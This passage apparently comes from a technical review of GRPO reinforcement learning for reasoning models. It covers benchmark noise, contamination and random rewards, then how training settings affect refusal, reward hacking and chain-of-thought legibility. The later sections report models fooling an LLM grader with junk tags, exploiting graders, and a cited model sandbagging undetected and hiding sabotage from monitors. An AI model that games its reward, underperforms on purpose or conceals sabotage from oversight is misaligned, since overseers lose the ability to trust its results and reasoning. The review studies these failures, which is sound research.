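| Base model | Before | After | Reasoning behaviours during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | Rare throughout |
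| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Common from the start, little change |

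With the same algorithm, whether new behaviour appeared depended largely on the base model. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because weaker models got simpler prompts and the team recommends matching problem difficulty to the model. But it shows why results from Qwen2.5, which most replications of R1-Zero use, may not carry over to other model families.

The averages also don't show what the weaker models learned. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K's school problems rose from 21.2% to 75.0%, which accounts for two thirds of its average gain, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at about zero. Much of its improvement could therefore come from learning to answer simple questions properly, which a base model doesn't do reliably.

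Starting accuracy is also a poor guide to what a model can learn. In Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO runs on Llama-3.2-3B, the original model rose from 3.3% to 6.8% on five benchmarks, and a version with further pretraining on mathematics rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third version, also trained on questions joined to their answers, had the lowest score before reinforcement learning (0.14%) and the highest afterwards (20.7%), so its starting score must have reflected little of what it knew.

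### How a prompt template can create a gain

A prompt template is the fixed text around each question. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks between one pair of tags, then answers between another. The Qwen template uses the chat markers of Qwen's assistant models and asks for step-by-step reasoning with the answer in a box. Liu and colleagues tested two base models with each template, with four worked examples, and with the question alone. The last row gives each model's score after training with Dr. GRPO and the Qwen template.

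| Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.1 | 51.4 |

(The paper lists an AIME score of 0.2 for the 7B model without a template. This must be a misprint for 20.0, because only that value gives the average of 38.2.)

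Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's accuracy by 24.9 points over the base model's score with the Qwen template. But the base model scores 11.7 points higher with no template, which is its best prompt, so the improvement over that score is 13.2 points. The same comparison removes about half of the smaller model's 17.9-point gain. The remaining gains are substantial, but a paper that used the R1 template as its baseline could report a much larger improvement for the same final model.

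The team also trained the 1.5B model with each template. The runs started with very different scores, but all could reach about 40% with suitable training questions. The model needed a broad set of questions to reach that score with the R1 template, while with the Qwen template it did best when trained on GSM8K, whose questions are much easier than those in the tests. This suggests that the model mainly had to learn when to use mathematics it already knew.

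Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a question with no template the prompt closest to its training data. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answer more questions with a suitable template than without one. No single prompt is therefore fair to every model family, and the best baseline for a model is its score with the prompt on which it does best.

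The start of a response can have a similar effect. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model habitually opened with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from GRPO.

### What one or two AIME problems mean

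AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. The upper figure is probably a range instead, because independent sampling can't produce so large a deviation. If a model solves problem $j$ with probability $p_j$, the standard deviation of its score in one evaluation is

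$$\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{30}p_j(1-p_j)}$$

which is at most 9.1 points, reached when every problem is a coin flip. The deviations in the team's own results table are mostly between 3 and 8 points.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or 1.4 problems. If two equally good models with this deviation are each evaluated once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.0 problems. Their scores would differ by at least one problem about 80% of the time, and by at least two a little under half the time. A two-problem lead (6.7 points) from a single evaluation is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better.

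Averaging over several evaluations reduces the noise. The table shows how large a difference must be for chance alone to produce it less than about 5% of the time.

| Evaluations averaged per model | Standard deviation of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 32 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 64 | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |

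If the answers of DAPO's model varied as much as these, its gains of one point from token-mean averaging and two points from clip-higher are within the sampling noise of 32 evaluations.

More evaluations don't remove the luck of which problems the exam happened to contain. At 28.7% accuracy, a single attempt at each of 30 randomly chosen problems gives a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Sampling accounts for 4.8 of these, and since independent sources add as squares, the choice of problems contributes

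$$\sqrt{8.3^2-4.8^2}\approx 6.8$$

points. Two models that take the same exam share much of this luck, so it matters less for comparing them than for comparing one year's AIME with another's.

Other evaluation choices also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters and found AIME scores up to eight points apart. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, though part of that gap could be chance because each score came from three seeds.

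### Retesting published models

Two published AIME 2024 scores show the effect of relying on one evaluation. Zeng and colleagues report 40.0% in one run of their trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but an average of 24.0% over 32 runs. The Dr. GRPO paper reports 43.3% for Oat-Zero-7B, trained from the same base. Under common conditions, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested both models and LIMR, which was also trained from this base with reinforcement learning. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over ten seeds, or three for MATH-500.

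| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 76.9 ± 1.8 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

Oat-Zero's original score is about five standard deviations above its retested average, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. This produces one fixed set of answers, which can score above or below the average.

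Reinforcement learning clearly helped on MATH-500, where scores rose by 12 to 15 points, far more than the noise. On AIME 2025, none of the three models improved by more than two points. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits to older benchmarks. But the untrained model's accuracy also drops by 12 points between the two exams, so part of the cause must be something other than reinforcement learning, either a harder exam or what the base model saw during pretraining.

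Gains were smaller when training started from a distilled model. Of the retested versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks, for example from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. The improvements reported for several others disappeared in the retest.

### Benchmarks the model may have seen

If benchmark questions and solutions were in the pretraining data, a model can give the right answer without working it out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and measured how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

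| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2% for LiveMathBench, a difference that guessing can't explain. Short endings are sometimes guessable, because the same model, when shown 80% of each question, completed the text of 16.7% of the questions in AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model. But when 40% of the question is missing, exact completions are strong evidence that the model had seen the text.

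Many comparisons of GRPO settings use Qwen2.5 models and these older benchmarks. Such comparisons can still be valid despite contamination, because the models being compared start with the same memorised material. But a setting could score higher because it brings out memorised answers more reliably, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish this from better reasoning.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also argues that contamination explains why random rewards improve Qwen's scores. In this view, clipping reinforces outputs the model already gives high probability, which on MATH-500 are often memorised answers. To test this, the researchers generated RandomCalculation, a new set of arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain,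 and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

The new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than contamination, however. They require long decimal calculations, which the model does poorly, and the reward isn't simply 1 or 0. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, it is approximately

$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,1)-\tfrac12\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},1\right)$$

An answer of 90 still earns 0.45 when the correct value is 100, so a rising reward may partly reflect closer approximations. The test changes the task and the reward as well as the contamination.

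In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which is that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the questions. Their main evidence comes from Operation, part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of its questions, even when given 80% of the text.

| Test and model | Untrained | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
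|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Operation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |

The Operation results show that random rewards can raise scores without contamination, but contamination may still play a part on MATH-500. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that even *Reasoning or Memorization?* tentatively attributes small gains on LiveMathBench to better formatting or dormant ability, so both explanations can be right, for different benchmarks.

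A third possible explanation is that random rewards made up for a low starting score caused by the prompt or evaluation. In *Mirage or Method?*, Qwen2.5-7B starts at 40.8% on MATH-500 and reaches 57.5% with random rewards, but Hochlehnert et al. and Zeng et al. both measured 64.6% for the same model without training. Recovery from the low start could therefore account for all of the random-reward gain on MATH-500 and some of the gain on Operation. Correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score to 71.0%, above both baselines, and gave the best result on every task in the comparison.

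### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training adds abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the main evidence for the second view, which is that training often raises accuracy on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base model solves about as many problems or more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training combines steps the model can already do into chains of reasoning it couldn't produce before. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral-Small-24B fits that view, since it stayed at least 13 points ahead of its base model with up to 128 attempts. The latest evidence, from October 2026, supports parts of both views. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write each response but inserted the trained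 model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain on AIME, while making the base model favour its own most likely responses brought no consistent gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training had removed some useful variety. The gain thus depends on a few tokens that the base model rarely chooses by itself, but each one changes everything written after it, so changing few tokens doesn't necessarily mean a small change in ability. Luck can also raise scores with so many attempts, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

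## Safety behaviour and the training settings behind it

Changing a few tokens can affect safety as well as accuracy. If a response to a harmful request opens with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", the rest of it tends to comply. Reasoning training usually rewards only correct answers. It doesn't reward a model for refusing harmful requests, leaving a flawed checker unexploited or writing reasoning that people can follow, so all three behaviours can change as side effects. Researchers have tested how GRPO's settings affect these behaviours much less than how they affect accuracy.

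### Refusal of harmful requests

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 1,418 harmful requests from five collections to six models trained with verifiable rewards and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of answers that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful, with each collection weighted by its number of requests.

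| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
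| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps safety guardrails intact. Harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 after fine-tuning. But the whole average fall comes from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that answered most harmful requests before training. The rate rose in the other four runs, including all three that started from an instruction-tuned model and so had guardrails to lose. The rise for the 32B model is more than three standard errors, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain it, although it comes from a single training run. The paper's statistical test pools all six runs, so a fall in some can hide a rise in others.

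The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because the fine-tuned models learned far more. Their AIME 2024 scores rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%. GRPO raised the same 32B model's score to only 16.7%, one more problem out of 30, and left its GSM8K and MATH-500 scores nearly unchanged. A model that has barely changed would probably keep most of its refusals under any algorithm.

One of the paper's ablations compares GRPO with REINFORCE++, a related policy-gradient method. The two models' HarmBench rates differ by almost 12 points, although the paper reports only a slight difference, which is true of a second evaluator that scores harm from 0 to 4. Neither result isolates the effect of the algorithm, because the GRPO model is the published SimpleRL-Zoo model, trained on GSM8K and MATH, while Cho and colleagues trained the REINFORCE++ model on GSM8K alone. The REINFORCE++ model also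 scored lower on MATH-500 than the model it started from. HarmBench doesn't count vague answers as harmful, so some of the REINFORCE++ model's apparent safety may be a loss of coherence.

### A bound that needs the KL term

The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect little drift. It starts from the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's original probability by $w=e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales. Here $g$ is the chance that the response earns the reward. If $s$ is the chance that it is safe, the change in the safety rate is

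$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the change is at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right]$$

This limit is loose at the small penalties common in practice. At $\beta=0.001$, $\pi^*$ puts practically all its probability on rewarded responses, so the limit for a prompt that the reference model solves with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 0.33 at $p=0.9$ and 1 at $p=0.5$. A safety rate can't change by more than 1, so the limit is uninformative for any prompt that the reference model solves at most half the time.

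The bound assumes a KL term. DAPO, Dr. GRPO and TRL's current defaults set $\beta$ to zero, which leaves no unique optimum for the theorem to describe. Cho and colleagues list a $\beta$ of 0.0001 for their 7B runs and 0.001 for the 32B run. They don't vary it at either model size, so their experiments don't test whether the penalty preserves refusals. The GRPO run with the largest rise used the larger $\beta$, but it also used the larger model.

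A more basic problem is that the formula treats each prompt separately and leaves out the parameters that all prompts share. On a harmful request, a mathematics reward is zero for every response, so $w$ is constant and the formula predicts no drift. But the training set contains only mathematics, so neither the reward nor the penalty is ever computed on harmful requests. The model's behaviour on those requests changes because of the shared parameters.

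### Staying close without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a reason for limited drift that doesn't depend on $\beta$. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO without a KL term in some runs and supervised fine-tuning in others. For each method they trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less. The comparison by Cho and colleagues doesn't control for accuracy on the new task.

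The best predictor of forgetting they found was $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on the new task's prompts. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly. They also checked a claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it changes few weights, and traced the sparse changes to BF16 rounding. With 32-bit training, the changes were no longer sparse and performance stayed the same.

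Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the science questions to find out what keeps the divergence small. GRPO and a version of Reinforce that learns only from right answers used the model's own samples. The other two objectives used responses from elsewhere, one with wrong examples and one without. Models trained on their own samples stayed close to the starting model under both methods, so GRPO's group comparison and negative advantages were not needed to keep the divergence small. A model fine-tuned on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot as little as that model did, so forgetting depends on the distribution the policy ends up with.

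They also prove, under idealised conditions, that policy gradient training finds the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. Real gradient steps only approximate this. Suppose a policy gives two right answers probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. The closest successful policy keeps the ratio of 3 to 1 between the right answers. But Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, note that with separate parameters for each prompt the ratio changes at a rate proportional to

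$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\propto(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

where $V$ is the success rate, so the more likely answer pulls ahead. If each answer has its own logit, the ratio reaches 24 to 1 by the time the success rate is 99%. The divergence from the starting policy, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is then 1.02, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that success rate. The policy stays fairly close but loses variety.

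The six benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, following instructions and programming, but not refusal. If refusals behave like these abilities, training on fresh samples should preserve most of them even at $\beta=0$, which would fit the small increases in the GRPO runs by Cho and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues also left out training on samples from an older version of the policy. Asynchronous sampling, many gradient steps per rollout and mismatched sampling and training software all move GRPO toward this kind of training, so these settings might affect refusal as much as the KL term does.

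### Reward hacking and the KL term

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Researchers have run better-controlled experiments on it because they can keep an exploitable reward fixed and change how the policy trains on it.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, taking one step per batch. In some runs a rule checked the answers, and in others a small language model, given the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three seeds for the smaller trained model.

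| Reward and model | Untrained | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 56.2 ± 1.0 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse than before training. With the penalty, the larger model scored almost 54 points higher than without it. Under the rule-based reward, the penalty made no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points. The rule-based results support the view of Liu and colleagues that a reliable rule removes the need for the penalty, while the judge results show how much can go wrong without it when the reward is less reliable.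 However, the 54-point difference was not checked with repeat runs, and the smaller model's gain from the penalty under the judge is within the noise.

In the last column, a penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient replaces the KL term. The penalty steers training towards regions where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks tend to lie on sharp peaks of the reward, and the gradient did grow as hacking began. They acknowledge that a flawed reward could also have a flat region of wrong answers, where the penalty would do harm.

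A stronger KL penalty can prevent reward hacking by preventing the model from learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks with ordinary GRPO exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases when tested with its training system prompt. Raising the KL weight suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar trade-off after varying the KL weight $\beta$ in Dr. GRPO training of a 1-billion-parameter model with a learned reward.

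Where the KL penalty applies may matter more than how strong it is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* computes the divergence only on the prompt tokens, to which a language model also assigns probabilities, and does not penalise the response. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was as good or better. Knowing only that a team used a KL term is therefore not enough to predict whether its model will hack.

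Ackermann and colleagues tested another variation, resetting the reference model, on a summarisation task with a learned reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed $\beta$ matched this result, so resetting does more than weaken the penalty. Resets did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Step size, algorithm and clipping

In theory, the KL-regularised optimum keeps the relative frequencies of equally rewarded responses, so it neither favours hacks over right answers nor removes them. If the base model gives a right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, these rates become about 80% and 20% at nearly perfect reward. Hacks become twice as common but remain a fifth of all rewarded responses.

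Li and colleagues tested how far real training departs from this prediction in a setting small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 multiplication problems, and the checker accepted one designated wrong answer on each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate constant.

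When only one of the 64 problems accepted a given wrong answer, training reduced the share of hacks among rewarded responses from about 0.13 to 0.025, averaged over ten seeds. The share fell because the other 63 problems penalised that answer and all problems shared the same weights. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, no problem penalised it, and the result depended on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, the share rose by 0.03, which is within the error margin. At 0.003, it rose by 0.60, with an increase in all ten seeds. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

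This is direct evidence that the learning rate can determine how much a policy hacks when the data, reward and starting model stay the same. However, the learning rate is not specific to any one algorithm, and Li and colleagues found the same dependence on shared wrong answers with both plain policy gradients and sampled GRPO. A large language model may also respond to the learning rate differently from a model that only multiplies single digits.

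Comparisons of whole algorithms give less consistent results. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of several sizes on exploitable rewards. At 2 billion parameters, models trained with GRPO hacked the reward far less than those trained with DAPO or RLOO, a simpler method that also uses other responses as its baseline. The ranking changed with model size. The paper recommends GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, but GRPO also raised the reward most slowly at the 2B size, so those models may have hacked less only because they learned more slowly. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would test this explanation. The paper also attributes DAPO's result to "decoupled clipping", but DAPO changes several settings at once, so it is hard to tell which one was responsible.

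*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found little difference between RLOO and GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to exploit a planted loophole under both, and the paper's detection score rose in the same way.

None of these language-model experiments varies the clip limits alone. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of noisy checkers, shows that clipping stays inactive when updates are small enough, so to a first approximation it wouldn't change the outcome. This is weak evidence about recipes with 16 steps per rollout, where clipping acts more often. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists GRPO-Guard, which regulates clipping, among the remedies for reward hacking in image generation. The image models exploit learned judgements of image quality, so the result may not apply to reasoning.

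Other studies keep the settings fixed and vary the data or the prompt. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) ran GRPO from two checkpoints fine-tuned on different mixtures of examples. After only 320 sampled responses per run, correctness had fallen from about 31% to 2.2% in one run and 0.5% in the other, while the checker accepted nearly everything.

Prompts can also change what a model learns from hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that broader misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, misalignment stayed about as low as in models that never hacked. The optimiser stayed the same in this comparison, so it shows that a model can learn the same exploit with very different side effects.

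### Readable reasoning

People and monitoring programs can check a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct only if the text is legible and reflects what the model is doing. Several training settings could affect this. For example, sequence-mean averaging may penalise gibberish too weakly. *DAPO* argues this from data on length and entropy, but does not measure legibility.

The KL term should favour text that resembles the reference model's, but GRPO's usual version only weakly counteracts a policy's shift towards a rare token, such as one that switches to another language. DeepSeek instead addressed language mixing by adding a bonus to R1's reward. R1-Zero was trained without this bonus but also started from a different checkpoint, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the bonus's effect.

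Reward hacking can also make text less readable, as it did with the brackets and tags in the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. There, the KL term improved readability indirectly by limiting the hack.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", so a change in response length alone is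 unlikely to explain the drop.

The overview doesn't give a loss function, clip limit or KL setting. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but doesn't name an algorithm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra's training resembles GRPO, let alone which setting might have reduced monitorability.

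According to OpenAI, Astra also differs from Sol in its pretraining data, the grading during reinforcement learning and the training against jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reports another difference, Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it out. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, and not necessarily because the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

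In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, rather than because it behaves better.

### A matched comparison

No study described here changes a single GRPO setting and measures refusal, hacking, legibility and accuracy on the same models. Such an experiment is feasible on a modest scale.

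The comparison should start from an instruction-tuned model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because a base model refuses few requests to begin with. One set of runs would use $\beta=0$ and the other $\beta=0.001$, with the same problems, reward, learning rate, software version and number of sampled responses. Dynamic sampling should be off, since it would let the two sets use different amounts of data.

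Comparing training settings requires several seeds per setting. Suppose the rate of harmful answers varies between training runs that differ only in seed, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. With one run per setting, a difference between settings would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than any increase that Cho and colleagues observed from reinforcement learning. With five runs per setting, a difference of about three points would be enough.

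The researchers should evaluate checkpoints throughout training and compare them at equal accuracy as well as at equal numbers of steps. Otherwise, a penalty that merely slows learning would look like a safety measure. At each checkpoint they would record:

- how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't count as safe
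- how often a monitor that reads the reasoning detects misconduct which the researchers can confirm independently, and how often the text changes language or becomes incoherent
- the divergence from the starting model, both on the training problems and on the harmful requests, which would test whether the pattern in *RL's Razor* extends to refusal.

Measuring reward hacking requires a second pair of runs in which the checker has a known flaw and a hidden, accurate checker measures true success. A third pair with random rewards would show how much safety behaviour changes when the policy has nothing correct to learn. With five seeds per setting, the three pairs take 30 runs.

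The same design works for other settings if they can affect training under the baseline configuration. For example, a test of clip-higher needs several gradient steps per rollout. To test the number of steps, researchers could split the same sampled responses into either one batch or 16, and should tune the learning rate separately for each. Otherwise, the 16-step version may drift further because it makes more updates, and the experiment would measure the effect of step size instead of the age of the samples.
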